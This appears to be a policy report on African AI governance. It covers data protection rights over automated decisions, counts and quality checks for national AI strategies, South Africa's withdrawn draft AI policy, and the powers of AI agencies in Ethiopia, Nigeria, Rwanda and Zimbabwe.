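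The counts of African data protection laws from October 2025 to May 2026 probably differ because some of the lower figures were out of date, or because researchers disagreed about borderline cases, such as a law that a parliament has passed but the government has not brought into force, rather than because legislatures passed ten new laws. The best current answer is "around 45 laws and 39 authorities", cited with its source and date. This total does not mean that all 45 countries give people rights over automated decisions. Data Protection Africa examined only 36 laws, so if the newer total is right, about nine countries have laws it did not cover.

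Even an operational authority may struggle to examine an algorithm, as Shehu and Onunwa found few regulators with the technical capacity to audit one. Senegal's authority, the CDP, has had trouble even carrying out inspections. In its September 2025 bulletin, it complained that some organisations kept postponing inspections or avoided receiving its inspectors, with excuses such as staff working from home or the office moving.

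### Whether anyone has enforced the right

It is hard to find a case in which an African authority or court has applied the automated decision clause to decide a dispute, though one may exist in a ruling that is unpublished or difficult to search for. The better-known cases involve other duties. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori found few enforcement actions specific to AI. The ones they mention, by the authorities of Senegal and Morocco, concerned facial recognition.

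More recent activity follows the same pattern. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026) reports that Kenya's authority found a microfinance bank liable for publishing a former employee's photograph without a legal basis, and ruled on unwanted marketing messages. Nigeria's commission was investigating digital lenders over suspected breaches of data protection law. That investigation could lead to a decision on automated loan refusals or could just as well concern how the lenders collect data.

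Kenya's courts have been willing to enforce other parts of the act. The Lawyers Hub reports that Justice Jairus Ngaah quashed the government's decision to roll out the Huduma Card, a digital identity card, because the state had not first done the data protection impact assessment that section 31 requires. The headnotes published by Kenya Law show that the case also raised the question of whether the applicants should have gone to the Data Commissioner first. A trader who is refused a loan could face the same objection, so it would be safer to complain to the Commissioner before suing.

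On 13 May 2026 the High Court ruled for 11 subscribers of Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecoms company. Amnesty Kenya's *If they hold your data they are now responsible for it* (2026) reports that their data, including mobile money transactions and betting patterns, had leaked from Safaricom's systems to betting companies. Both cases matter for AI systems, which also need impact assessments and secure data, but neither required the court to decide what "solely" means.

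The High Court also suspended the automated traffic fines. Of these cases, this one may come closest to testing the right, since the system notified motorists of offences without waiting for an officer's judgement. But JURIST presents the suspension as a test of due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, rather than of section 35.

Two petitions filed in Kenya in 2026 challenge AI systems more directly. In the first, three activists, John Wangal, Peter Agoro and Antony Manyara, sued the ICT minister and the ministry's principal secretary in the High Court at Kerugoya, in central Kenya. Citizen Digital's *Petitioners in court to stop deployment of high-risk AI systems in Kenya* reports that they asked the court to stop the government from deploying or authorising AI systems until it had decided the case. Nairobi Leo reported that on 5 February Justice Edward Muriithi declined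 to order this immediate halt because the request was too broad to grant without hearing the other side. His ruling did not decide the petition itself.

The activists argued that the 2019 act has no AI-specific rules on transparency, explanations of automated decisions or mandatory impact assessments for high-risk algorithms, according to Nation's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI framework certified urgent*. They have a point about explanations, which section 35 does not mention. They are less convincing on impact assessments, because section 31 already requires one for any high-risk use of personal data, with or without AI, and organisations must submit it 60 days before they start. The Huduma Card judgment shows that a court will enforce this requirement.

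The second petition, from April, is against Safaricom and relies on section 35 itself. The petitioner objects to Zuri, the company's AI customer service assistant, and to automated decisions about customers. The Standard's *Safaricom's Zuri on trial* quotes the complaint that customers get no clear account of the logic behind these decisions and no guarantee that a human will promptly reconsider them. According to HapaKenya's *Safaricom sued for violating consumer rights in their use of AI* (2026), the petition also covers customers whose credit limits dropped or whose accounts Safaricom flagged without explanation. The petitioner wants a forensic audit of the company's AI systems and a halt to automated decisions until Kenya has a proper regulatory framework.

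The credit limits are the more promising part of this case because cutting a trader's credit could well be a decision with legal or significant effects, while a chatbot's unhelpful answers mostly are not. Safaricom might show that its staff are involved, or rely on its contracts with customers. But if a machine alone cut the limits, the company still had to notify each customer in writing, whatever the contract says. A claim about missing notices would be easier to prove than one about an opaque system, and would give the court a reason to interpret section 35. The request to halt all automated decisions is much broader, and may meet the same resistance as the one in Kerugoya.

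### What data protection law leaves out

Even a well-enforced right of this kind helps only one person at a time. Suppose a lender's model favours people with long phone records in an area where women are less likely than men to own phones, as in rural Togo. The lender may refuse far more women than men even though its data about each applicant is correct. A woman who contests her refusal sees only her own file, which may look correct. Someone has to compare the results for thousands of applicants to find the pattern.

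Kenya has some protection against discriminatory automated decisions. Its 2021 regulations, as the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner summarises them, require organisations that make solely automated decisions to eliminate discriminatory effects and bias, and the Office's guidance calls for regular bias audits of credit scoring. But the duty in the regulations again applies only to solely automated decisions, so a lender might avoid it by involving a clerk. Kenya's constitution also guarantees equality, which gives victims of a discriminatory system another route to court. Akana and King'ori report that the African Union's AI strategy treats protection against algorithmic bias and discrimination as a gap that governments still need to fill.

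Other laws could fill some of these gaps. Kenya's AI bill would give people human review of automated decisions on matters such as loans, jobs, welfare and insurance, according to iAfrica (2026). But the Senate committee that examined the bill does not want it to proceed. Nigeria's consumer protection commission has published draft regulations that would restrict profiling and automated decisions that exploit vulnerable consumers.

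Data protection law does not apply to a system that uses no personal data. This is harmless when the system predicts which factory machine will break down, an example the Kenyan guidance gives of AI that needs no data protection impact assessment. It is more serious when a government uses such a system to distribute money, as Togo's Novissi scheme did when it chose the 100 poorest cantons from satellite-based estimates. A poor farmer in the canton ranked 101st lost the chance to apply, and neither Article 14.5 nor any of the national clauses would have covered that decision, because the model held no data about the farmer.

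## How to judge a national AI strategy or policy

Three of ALT Advisory's six questions are about plans: whether a country has adopted an AI strategy, drafted an AI policy, and included AI in its national development plan. African governments have produced many such plans since 2022, so much of the apparent progress in any count comes from these questions. But a government can get a "yes" on all three without changing anything for the people AI systems affect.

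### What counts as a strategy, a draft or a priority

A national AI strategy counts as adopted when someone who can commit the government, usually the cabinet or the head of government, has approved a final text. A document's title is a poor guide to its type. Ethiopia and Rwanda call theirs policies, and Yilma and Wodajo (2025) note in *Strategy as Governance* that some countries use "policy" and "strategy" for the same kind of document.

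A draft AI policy is a text the government is still writing or has opened for comment, and it may build on an existing strategy. Kenya could therefore get a "yes" on both questions in 2026, for its 2025–2030 strategy and for the AI and Emerging Technologies Policy it was still drafting in July.

If a national development plan only mentions AI in a list of promising technologies, that is weak evidence that the government treats it as a priority. A funded programme, or a target that a particular ministry has to meet, is much stronger evidence. These plans often cover about five years, and the next one may drop AI, so the assessment goes out of date when the plan ends.

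One document can easily count under two of these headings. Suppose a cabinet adopts a development plan with a long chapter on AI. An assessor would answer "yes" for the development plan, and a generous assessor might also count the chapter as a "partial" strategy, as ALT Advisory did with Uganda's plan for the fourth industrial revolution. Counting the document twice would make the country look more active than it is.

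The same document can be counted as both an adopted strategy and a draft, and this may have happened with Lesotho. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists Lesotho twice under 2025 in its case study *AI governance in Africa* (2026), once among countries that have adopted a strategy and once among those still developing one. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, wrote shortly after March 2025 that Lesotho had published a strategy in the previous six months. Governments also publish drafts, so all three entries may refer to the same document. To avoid double counting, an assessor can record each document once, with its status and date, and use it only for the question it fits best.

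### From 4 strategies to about 17

In June 2022 ALT Advisory could confirm four national AI strategies. In April 2026 the OECD listed 17 countries as having adopted one, a little under a third of the African Union's 55 members. The table compares the OECD's dates with those in Yilma and Wodajo's article and with later events.

| Country | OECD date | Yilma and Wodajo date | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
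| Mauritius | 2018 | 2018 | Update planned for 2026 |
| Egypt | 2020 | 2019 | Second edition in 2025 |
| Rwanda | 2022 | 2023 | – |
| Tunisia | 2022 | – | – |
| Benin | 2023 | 2023 | – |
| Ghana | 2023 | 2022 | Launched in March 2026 |
| Senegal | 2023 | 2023 | – |
| Zimbabwe | 2023 and 2026 | – | The OECD lists it twice |
| Algeria | 2024 | 2021 | – |
| Ethiopia | 2024 | 2024 | – |
| Mauritania | 2024 | – | – |
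| Zambia | 2024 | – | Launched in November 2024 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 2025 | – | – |
| Kenya | 2025 | – | Launched in March 2025 |
| Lesotho | 2025 | – | The OECD also lists it as still drafting |
| Libya | 2025 | – | Launched in June 2026 |
| Nigeria | 2025 | – | – |

The two sources agree on the date for only four of the eight countries they both cover. The most likely reason is that they date different events. A government may finish a text in one year, approve it in another and launch it in a third. Ghana has three dates, the latest four years after the earliest. Anyone who counted Ghana as an adopter in 2023 was probably counting a document the government had written but not yet launched.

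Libya's dates differ in the same way. On 12 June 2026, *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reported a launch that the OECD had already recorded under 2025. Zimbabwe has two dates, 2023 and 2026, possibly because the 2023 text was a draft or because the government later replaced it.

Counts also differ in which countries they include. Morocco and Sierra Leone were two of ALT Advisory's four adopters in 2022, but neither is on the OECD's list. The OECD probably applied a narrower definition, or one of the lists contains a mistake, since someone would likely have noticed if a government had repealed its strategy. There is some evidence against counting Morocco as an adopter in 2022, because Yilma and Wodajo write that no AI strategy preceded the country's AI bills. An assessor would have to find the document ALT Advisory relied on and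 check whether AI was its main subject.

Counts of adopted strategies also differ, probably because some include drafts. According to the OECD's dates, 12 countries had adopted strategies by the end of 2024. The Global Center, writing a few months later, counted at least eight adopters, plus five countries that had finished a draft or were working on one. The totals come close if several of the countries the OECD counts as adopters by then had only drafts, as Ghana seems to have had.

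Even so, most of the growth since 2022 is real. According to the OECD's dates, only Mauritius and Egypt certainly had strategies by June 2022, and about 15 more countries have adopted one since. If Morocco and Sierra Leone are counted too, the total rose from 4 to 19, which is still an increase of 15.

The events of 2026 have changed the dates of strategies more than the number of countries that have one. Ghana, Zimbabwe and Libya were already among the 17, and an updated edition in Mauritius would not add a country. Togo might raise the total, since it was still developing its strategy as of a March 2026 workshop but seems to have had one by July. Burundi and Mozambique are in neither category of the OECD's list, so a confirmed adoption by either would also raise it.

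The best short answer for December 2026 is therefore "about 17". The count falls to 16 if Lesotho is left out as unconfirmed, and rises to 20 if Lesotho is kept and Morocco, Sierra Leone and Togo are added. Any total should come with a list of the countries counted, since the number alone doesn't show which were included.

### A checklist for quality

A strategy can be anything from a funded programme to a collection of hopes. Six items help to tell them apart.

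| Item | Good evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A cabinet decision that says which public bodies must follow the strategy | A launch event |
| Budget | Amounts in the national budget | A promise to attract funding |
| Responsible body | An existing body with authority over the ministries involved | A body that the strategy only proposes |
| Deadlines | A date for each action, with enough time to carry it out | "Short term" and "long term" |
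| Measurable targets | A number, a starting point and a date | A promise to "strengthen" or "promote" something |
| Public reporting | A commitment to publish progress at fixed intervals | An internal review |

The budget probably deserves the most attention, because even a precise target is usually not carried out without money, and a ministry that has money can fix a vague target later. The OECD reports that tight public finances, falling development aid and competing priorities make strategies hard to fund, especially because the benefits of AI take years to appear. It also found that monitoring systems were still emerging in most countries, so assessors should not assume that anyone is checking whether targets have been met.

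The Global Center's review of the Kenyan and Zambian strategies shows how the checklist works in practice. Kenya's strategy, launched in March 2025, runs until 2030. Zambia's, launched in November 2024, covers only 2024 to 2026.

According to the Global Center, Zambia's strategy extends the mandate of the country's information and communications technology regulator to cover AI regulation and ethical compliance. A government can use a strategy to ask a regulator to pay attention to AI, but the regulator normally needs a statutory power to fine a company. An assessor should therefore check whether the existing law is broad enough to cover AI or parliament has amended it.

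Both strategies include plans to attract funding, but the Global Center found it unclear how the countries would do so, and worried that the need for investment might push ethical concerns aside. The Tony Blair Institute, the government of Finland and a programme of the US aid agency USAID all contributed to the writing of Zambia's strategy. Such help can improve a strategy, but the Global Center asks whose priorities the strategy then reflects.

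Zambia does better than Kenya at assigning responsibility for AI. Its technology and science ministry is to bring AI into the wider economy, while the Smart Zambia Institute handles AI in public administration. Both bodies already exist, which gives them an advantage over the council and working groups that the strategy also proposes. The Global Center describes no similar division of work for Kenya.

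Zambia's plan sets exact deadlines for the first 100 days, the first year and the second year, but they seem unrealistic. The Global Center considered this period too short for a country that still has to provide reliable electricity and connect its rural areas. The second year ended in November 2026, so an assessor can now compare every promised action with what the government did. Kenya's longer period is more realistic, but assessors can't make a final judgement on it until 2030.

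The Global Center gives Kenya some credit for measurable targets. Its strategy has time-bound recommendations, such as setting up AI hubs inside special economic zones, while many governments offer only "an AI fund" or "public-private partnerships". Kenya also began by assessing its readiness for AI, which provides a baseline for measuring later progress. The review mentions no commitment by either country to publish progress reports, so an assessor should check each strategy's monitoring chapter for one before marking this item.

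On this evidence, Kenya's strategy has better targets, while Zambia's assigns work more clearly. Both have shortcomings, and neither would have helped a Kenyan household that the health insurer overcharged. According to the Global Center, both countries want to use AI in health care and education, where mistakes can do serious harm, but have not shown how they would make organisations comply. It adds that both have already struggled to enforce their data protection laws.

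### Whether strategies lead to laws and institutions

Yilma and Wodajo define a strategy as a detailed plan for reaching long-term goals, and argue that African governments have too often stopped at producing one. Governments carry out a strategy through laws and agencies, which in many countries come after it, so a strategy is a sensible place to start. But Yilma and Wodajo see little sign that African countries are moving from strategy to law. They warn that unless robust governance follows, policymakers will be "settling for less" than their counterparts in other regions.

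The European Union also began this way. In April 2018 the European Commission published a communication on AI that proposed ethics guidelines, which an expert group wrote the following year. In December 2018 the Commission issued a coordinated plan that hinted at new legislation to fill gaps in the rules on safety and liability. Yilma and Wodajo trace the EU's AI Act to that plan. The Act entered into force more than six years after the communication.

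By the EU's timetable, most African countries are not late. Of the 17 that the OECD lists as having adopted a strategy, 13 did so in 2023 or later, and a country that adopted one in 2023 and moved at the EU's speed would have a law in 2029. Only Mauritius and Egypt have clearly had as long as the EU. Since adopting their strategies, Mauritius appears to have added only its 2021 licensing rules, and Egypt only a governance framework and a second edition of its strategy. Both cases support Yilma and Wodajo's argument, though two countries are a small sample.

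The EU's plan also pointed towards legislation from an early stage, and an assessor can check whether an African strategy does the same. Ethiopia's 2024 policy calls itself a "foundational document" for later legislation, and the country's AI institute has been drafting a law. The 2025 draft, which Yilma and Wodajo cite article by article, would prohibit certain AI systems, define the institute's powers as a regulator and set criminal penalties. The draft does not change Ethiopia's "no" on AI legislation, but it is good evidence that the government meant the policy to lead to legislation.

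Other countries have introduced AI bills without first adopting a strategy, so a strategy is not a necessary first step. A bill was introduced in Nigeria's House of Representatives in October 2024, before the country's 2025 strategy, and Yilma and Wodajo report that Morocco's bills were not backed by a strategy. They name Morocco and Ethiopia as the only countries with a legislative process on AI, which overlooks the Nigerian bill.

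Kenya's experience gives less support to the idea that plans prepare the way for laws. The country already had an AI strategy when the Senate committee asked for a national policy before any AI law, so the lack of a second plan became a reason to delay legislation.

The OECD argues that most African countries can start from their existing rules on data protection, consumer protection and cybersecurity without first passing a law on AI, and that enforcing these rules better may achieve more than creating new institutions. Its disagreement with Yilma and Wodajo is limited, because they accept that several sector laws could implement a strategy as well as one general law. A fair test of an older strategy is whether it has produced any binding rule or working institution, even if the rule is only an amendment to a data protection act.

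### South Africa's withdrawn policy

South Africa has been working on an AI policy since April 2024, when it produced its first discussion document. A policy framework followed in August, according to ITWeb, a South African technology news site, so the OECD lists the country as having a framework, with a strategy under development. Progress was slow even before the draft ran into trouble. ITWeb reports that in February 2026 the firm Ellipsis noted concern that the government would probably not finish the policy until 2027.

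South Africa's cabinet approved a draft AI policy for public comment on 25 March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April, with comments due by 10 June. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news agency.

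Outsiders found the problem, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. An organisation called Article One wrote to the minister on 24 April about problems in the draft, and the next day the news outlet News24 reported that some of the references did not exist. At least six of the 67 references in the 86-page document were fictitious. Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

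His department gave Parliament a fuller but less clear-cut account on 26 May. The director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said the references came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. The committee's chair asked whether the false references had come from that document, but Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it because the investigation was still open. She also said that two officials, by then suspended, had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft without telling anyone. The Chilean document may have already contained the false references, or a chatbot may have invented them during translation or editing.

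In either case, someone who looked up the references would have noticed. Malatsi told MPs that his office had not checked each one and that the department had no system for detecting undeclared AI use by staff, ITWeb reported. Even a partial check would probably have caught the problem, because if six of the 67 references were false, a random sample of 20 had roughly a 90% chance of including at least one of them. An assessor can check a sample of any strategy's references in an afternoon, and this is worth adding to the six items on the checklist.

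Whether the minister had to withdraw the whole document is debatable. *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes Malatsi's view that people had not widely contested the policy's substance before the discovery. The department could have saved months by correcting the list and keeping the consultation open. But the public would then have been commenting on proposals whose evidence nobody had verified, and the department had just misused the technology it wanted to set standards for. The country's science academy, ASSAf (2026), called the withdrawal an opportunity to bring in more scientific rigour and expert oversight. The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026).

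Correcting the draft's references would not have fixed its other weaknesses. The Government Gazette's *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) sets out a year-by-year timetable, which is more than many strategies do. However, its second year is 2026/27, so if these are the government's financial years, the first had ended before the public saw the draft. In the second year, the government planned to apply rules to high-risk uses of AI while also designing the institutions and finding the money. On the checklist, the draft would have scored well on deadlines and badly on its budget.

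To repair the policy, Malatsi appointed a panel of seven unpaid experts, chaired by Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand. The panel reviews the evidence, recommends real sources to replace the false ones and advises on changes, and the department still does the drafting. When MPs asked whether the government had the ability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field, Malatsi answered, "The truth of the matter is we don't." Some MPs suspected the department of using the two suspended officials as scapegoats, and Malatsi accepted that the department's systems had failed as well as its people.

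The new draft may also be a different kind of policy. *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, July 2026) reported that the government would provide guidelines and leave sectors to write their own AI strategies. The withdrawn draft had planned both national guidelines and sector strategies, so the change may be smaller than the headline suggests. The change would still make South Africa harder to assess, because a health strategy could be finished years before one for transport.

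The timetable has slipped since May, when the department planned to send the new draft to the cabinet by November 2026 and open it for comment in January 2027. Malatsi hoped then to have a finished policy by the end of the financial year in March. By September he was promising only that the draft would reach the cabinet by March, according to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. In late October, van Rooyen (2026) confirmed the March date in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* and reported that public comment would come only afterwards. The second consultation will therefore probably start about a year after the first.

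South Africa's AI policy was still under review on 16 November, when Malatsi joined the president's delegation to Silicon Valley (Patel, 2026, *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley*). Eight days later, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (TechCentral, 2026) reported that the officials rewriting the policy had told MPs they had no mandate to brief them. The MPs' committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, so Parliament might start on a law before the government finishes its policy.

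In December 2026 South Africa should get a "no" for an adopted strategy. For a draft policy, "partial" is the fairest answer, because the 2024 framework is public and officials are working on a new text, but there is no current draft that the public can read. Between 10 and 26 April, the answer for a draft policy would have been a clear "yes", even though the draft available then cited at least six invented sources.

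## How to judge an AI task force, agency or regulator

ALT Advisory asks whether a country has an expert body to guide its adoption of AI, but not what that body can do. South Africa could therefore get a "yes" for the seven unpaid experts who are helping it repair its AI policy, just as it could for a regulator with hundreds of inspectors. In 2022 about a quarter of African countries had an expert body.

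### Five types of body

Governments use names such as "council", "centre" and "agency" loosely, so an assessor should classify a body by what it does.

| Type | Main work | What it can do to a company or ministry | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary task force | Writes a report or reviews a policy, then disbands | Nothing | South Africa's panel of seven experts |
| Advisory council | Makes recommendations to the government | Nothing directly | Algeria's Scientific Council for AI |
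| Research institute | Studies and builds AI systems, trains people | Nothing, unless a law adds powers | Nigeria's National Centre for AI and Robotics |
| Promotion agency | Attracts investment and gets AI projects going | Offer or withhold support | Rwanda's National AI Agency |
| Regulator | Applies binding rules | Inspect, order changes, punish | Kenya's data protection authority |

Some bodies mix these types. Egypt's National Council for AI, Quantum Computing and Emerging Technologies recommends legal and economic measures, as an advisory council would, but it also oversees how the government carries out its AI strategy. Buza and Taha report that the communications minister chairs it. This may make other ministries take the council more seriously, but the council is unlikely to criticise the minister's projects.

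### Seven questions to ask

The most useful question is what powers the body has, which an assessor can tell from the verbs in its founding text. A body that can only "advise", "coordinate" or "promote" has no power over a company that ignores it, while one that can "inspect", "order" or "fine" does. The other six questions help an assessor judge whether a body with such powers could use them, and whether a body without them does anything useful.

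The legal basis determines how easily a government can get rid of the body. Normally only parliament can abolish a body created by statute, but a cabinet that created one by its own decision can usually abolish it at its next meeting, which may make the body cautious about embarrassing ministers. If every task in the body's mandate is about growth, skills and investment, its staff have little reason to spend time on complaints.

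Budget and staff show whether the body can do its job. According to iAfrica, a May 2026 report by the Lawyers Hub and AFD warned that the credibility of Kenya's proposed AI commissioner would depend on proper funding from the start. The source of the money also matters, because a body that depends on fees from AI sales has a reason to favour more sales. An assessor should also ask whether any of the staff could test a model, because a regulator without such people has to rely on what companies tell it.

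A body's independence from the ministry that promotes AI depends mostly on who appoints and dismisses its head and who sets its budget. A practical test is whether the body could publicly criticize a system the minister had just launched and still have the same director a year later. Published output is the easiest of the seven to check. A task force should have published its report, and a regulator should have published decisions. If an agency with regulatory powers has published only news of workshops and partnerships, it is probably working as a promotion agency.

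### Ethiopia's AI Institute as seller and regulator

The Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute does the work of several types of body. The Council of Ministers created it in place of an earlier research and development centre through Regulation 510/2022, in force since 23 April 2022. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Ministers Regulation No. 510/2022 establishing Artificial Intelligence Institute* describes it as an autonomous federal body that answers to the prime minister and whose funding includes government allocations and service fees. According to Yilma and Wodajo's summary of Article 6 of the regulation, the Institute leads research, develops and markets AI products, drafts national AI policies and laws, helps law enforcement with AI-enabled crime, and regulates private-sector AI research and development.

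The Institute is already a developer. It worked with the Federal Supreme Court on a system, deployed in January 2024, that transcribes hearings and has a chatbot for tracking cases, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Ethiopia's emerging AI in criminal justice* (2026). By the end of 2025 the system covered 24 federal branches. The Institute also developed a crime-reporting app with the federal police. In February 2026 it opened an innovation facility at its headquarters with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and Addis Ababa University, according to UNDP's *Ethiopia Launches an AI UniPod* (2026).

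Suppose a start-up in Addis Ababa develops a better way to transcribe court hearings in Afaan Oromo, one of Ethiopia's main languages. The Institute has its own transcription project with the Supreme Court of Oromia, so it would be both the start-up's competitor and its regulator. It could demand technical details that would help its own engineers, or delay the start-up by requesting more tests. Even if the Institute's staff did neither, the start-up could not be sure of that, and investors might prefer companies that stay out of the Institute's markets.

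The conflict also affects people who don't compete with the Institute. If the Institute's transcription system garbled a witness's testimony, the Institute would have to admit a fault in a product that may earn it fees. It might not even have a duty to investigate as a regulator, because the power Yilma and Wodajo describe covers the private sector's work, not the Institute's own.

That power is also narrower than it may sound. A bank that buys a finished credit-scoring model from abroad is doing neither research nor development, so the Institute may have no say over how the bank uses it. The University of Leeds' *Dr Kinfe Yilma visits Addis Ababa to address the governance of AI* calls the Institute "the national regulatory body of AI", which seems to go further than the 2022 regulation. Ethiopia's draft AI law may settle how far the Institute's powers extend. The Institute's legal team worked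 on the draft, and Yilma commented on it. Agencies often help to write the laws they will apply, but the Institute also sells the kind of product this law would regulate.

One practical argument for the arrangement is that if AI specialists are scarce, spreading them over several agencies could leave each one too weak. Another is that engineers who have built a court transcription system know how such systems fail. These are good reasons for a regulator to borrow the Institute's engineers, but not for the Institute to make decisions about its competitors.

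Ethiopia has some safeguards, but none seems designed for this conflict. The 2024 AI policy gives the Ministry of Innovation and Technology policy oversight and provides for a national steering committee. The ministry and the committee could set general limits, but a start-up would need someone to review an individual decision. The Institute's autonomy protects it from interference by a ministry, but doesn't help when the competing interests are all inside the Institute.

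The best existing check is probably data protection law. The Ethiopian Communications Authority, a telecoms regulator, enforces a 2024 statute that gives people a right to human intervention in solely automated decisions. The Authority is separate from the Institute and could in principle examine a court or police system that uses personal data. However, the prime minister appoints the Authority's director general and board, so both organisations ultimately depend on the same person. Data protection law would also do little for a start-up complaining of unfair competition.

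The government could reduce the conflict without creating another agency. It could put the Institute's regulatory staff under a separate head with a separate budget, have an outside body review the Institute's own products, and require published reasons for every decision about a private company. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026) reported in September that the Council of Ministers had sent parliament a bill on the powers and responsibilities of federal executive bodies. The bill may soon offer a chance to change the Institute's position. An assessor should check the final text for any change to the Institute's duties or to whom it answers.

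### Nigeria, Rwanda and Zimbabwe

Few of the newer bodies have Ethiopia's problem, because few of them regulate anyone.

| Body | Closest type | Basis | Reported power to inspect or punish companies | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia's AI Institute | Research institute that also sells and regulates | Council of Ministers regulation, 2022 | Regulates private research and development; penalties only in a draft law | Operating |
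| Nigeria's National Centre for AI and Robotics | Research institute | Part of the state's IT agency, 2020 | None | Established |
| Nigeria's AI Trust | Advisory council | Government decision, 2025 | None | Established |
| Rwanda's National AI Agency | Promotion agency | Cabinet approval, June 2026 | None | Senior officials appointed in October 2026 |
| Zimbabwe's planned bodies | Undetermined | National AI strategy, 2026 | None | Not operating in May 2026 |

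Nigeria set up its National Centre for AI and Robotics in November 2020 under the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), which carries out the communications ministry's technology policy. Buza and Taha describe the centre as the government's designated body for AI research, capacity building and governance, but mention no power to inspect or fine companies. Nigerian legislators have proposed separate bodies to regulate AI, which suggests that they don't regard the centre as a regulator.

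NITDA itself has more power than its AI centre. Under guidelines it issued in February 2025, federal public institutions need its approval to buy AI-enabled IT systems worth ₦10 million or more. It could, for example, stop a ministry from buying such a system to choose who receives welfare payments. An assessor who looked only at bodies with "AI" in their names would miss this oversight. Its weakness is NITDA's lack of independence, since NITDA also promotes AI and plans to have 80% of its own staff using AI tools.

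The AI Trust, established in the same month, consists of AI experts and ministers. Its value depends on whether the ministers act on the experts' advice. An assessor could check this by comparing any recommendations the Trust has published with later decisions. Because ministers sit on it, the Trust is a poor judge of the government's own systems. The government also plans an expert group on AI ethics, which should not count as progress until it has members.

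Rwanda's agency is newer and has a clearer purpose. The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency* quotes the technology minister, Paula Ingabire, calling it "Rwanda's central engine for AI implementation and ecosystem development". She named five problems for it to solve: slow implementation and shortages of usable data, computing power, talent and investment. Its mandate includes ethics and safety, but none of the five problems is about people harmed by AI systems, and neither the minister nor the later news reports mention powers to inspect or punish.

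The minister presented the agency as a promoter of AI, so it would be unfair to call it a failed regulator. It has started quickly in that role. The cabinet approved it on 8 June 2026, and allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported on 28 October that the president had appointed chief officers for operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships. The new operations chief, Olivier Twagirayezu, previously ran the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a programme to get AI into health, education and agriculture. In June, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) put the hub's funding at about 25 billion Rwandan francs, from partners such as the Gates Foundation. An assessor should ask how much of the agency's own budget also comes from donors.

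The agency may have weakened an existing check. Rwanda's 2023 AI policy called for a Responsible AI Office inside the technology ministry, and the OECD describes that office as responsible for monitoring and evaluating how the policy was carried out. iAfrica reports that the new agency takes over from the ministry's AI office. If evaluation has moved with the other duties, the agency will both run the government's AI projects and evaluate them. Rwandans will probably have to rely on the country's Data Protection Office to oversee how AI systems use personal data. UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) describes that office as a guardian of data ethics.

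Some coverage overstated how new Rwanda's agency is. The headline of *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (Whitehead, 2026) called Rwanda the first African country with a dedicated AI institution, while The New Times called the agency only Rwanda's first. Nigeria's centre dates from 2020, and *Ethiopia Sets Sight on AI Leadership in Africa*, from the Ethiopian state news agency ENA, quotes Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed's claim that Ethiopia founded Africa's first AI institute that same year. Rwanda could be first only under a narrow definition, such as an agency whose main job is to deploy AI across the country.

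In May 2026, the Lawyers Hub and AFD reported that none of the bodies in Zimbabwe's new AI strategy was operating yet, and they treated this gap as the main difficulty in carrying the strategy out. But Zimbabwe's president had launched the strategy only that March or April, according to Tech Hive Advisory, so the finding is weak evidence of whether the government will keep its promises. Rwanda took less than five months to go from cabinet approval to senior appointments. It is reasonable to expect Zimbabwe to have at least named some leaders and set aside some money by December 2026, and an assessor should look for both before changing "planned" to "operating". The same applies to Ghana, whose 2025–2035 strategy announced a Responsible AI Authority and a Responsible AI Office. Neither was working as an independent body in July 2026.

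### Giving the job to existing regulators

A government that wants oversight sooner can give it to a regulator that already has offices, inspectors and legal powers. Data protection authorities are the obvious candidates, since most African countries have a working one.

Nigeria's data protection commission already receives compliance audit reports from organisations, which record how they follow data protection law. Tech Hive Advisory reported in its update for March and April 2026 that the commission would also use these reports to judge whether organisations were meeting their AI-related duties.

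Suppose a lender uses a model to refuse loans. Besides testing and monitoring the model, the lender must carry out an impact assessment, because the directive under Nigeria's data protection act treats automated decisions as a high-risk use of data. The lender's audit report should show whether it did these things. If the report mentions automated loan decisions but no assessment, the commission can demand the documents and, if it finds a breach, order changes or impose a penalty. This process needs no new agency, and the commission can compare many lenders without waiting for a customer to complain.

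However, an audit report may leave out problems that the commission does not ask about. A lender's documents could all be in order while its model discriminated against women, and the commission would not notice unless it asked for results broken down by sex. The reports also come from the organisations under scrutiny, so the commission would have to check a sample of them against the systems themselves. It has some experience to build on, having published a guide in November 2025 based on impact assessments of nine early-stage AI innovators.

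The limits of the commission's legal authority are also unclear. Tech Hive Advisory believes the commission has extended the audits beyond their original purpose in the statute. The commission has clear authority to enforce the directive's duties on testing and monitoring, because they concern personal data. If it penalised a company for breaking a broader principle of AI ethics, the company could argue in court that no law gave the commission that power. An amendment to the act would remove this doubt.

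Chad's bill, which its Senate has adopted, would make the data protection authority responsible for AI by statute. But it would also make the authority responsible for cybersecurity, cybercrime, electronic transactions, video surveillance, drones, social networks and digital platforms, and a small authority with that many duties may never get round to AI.

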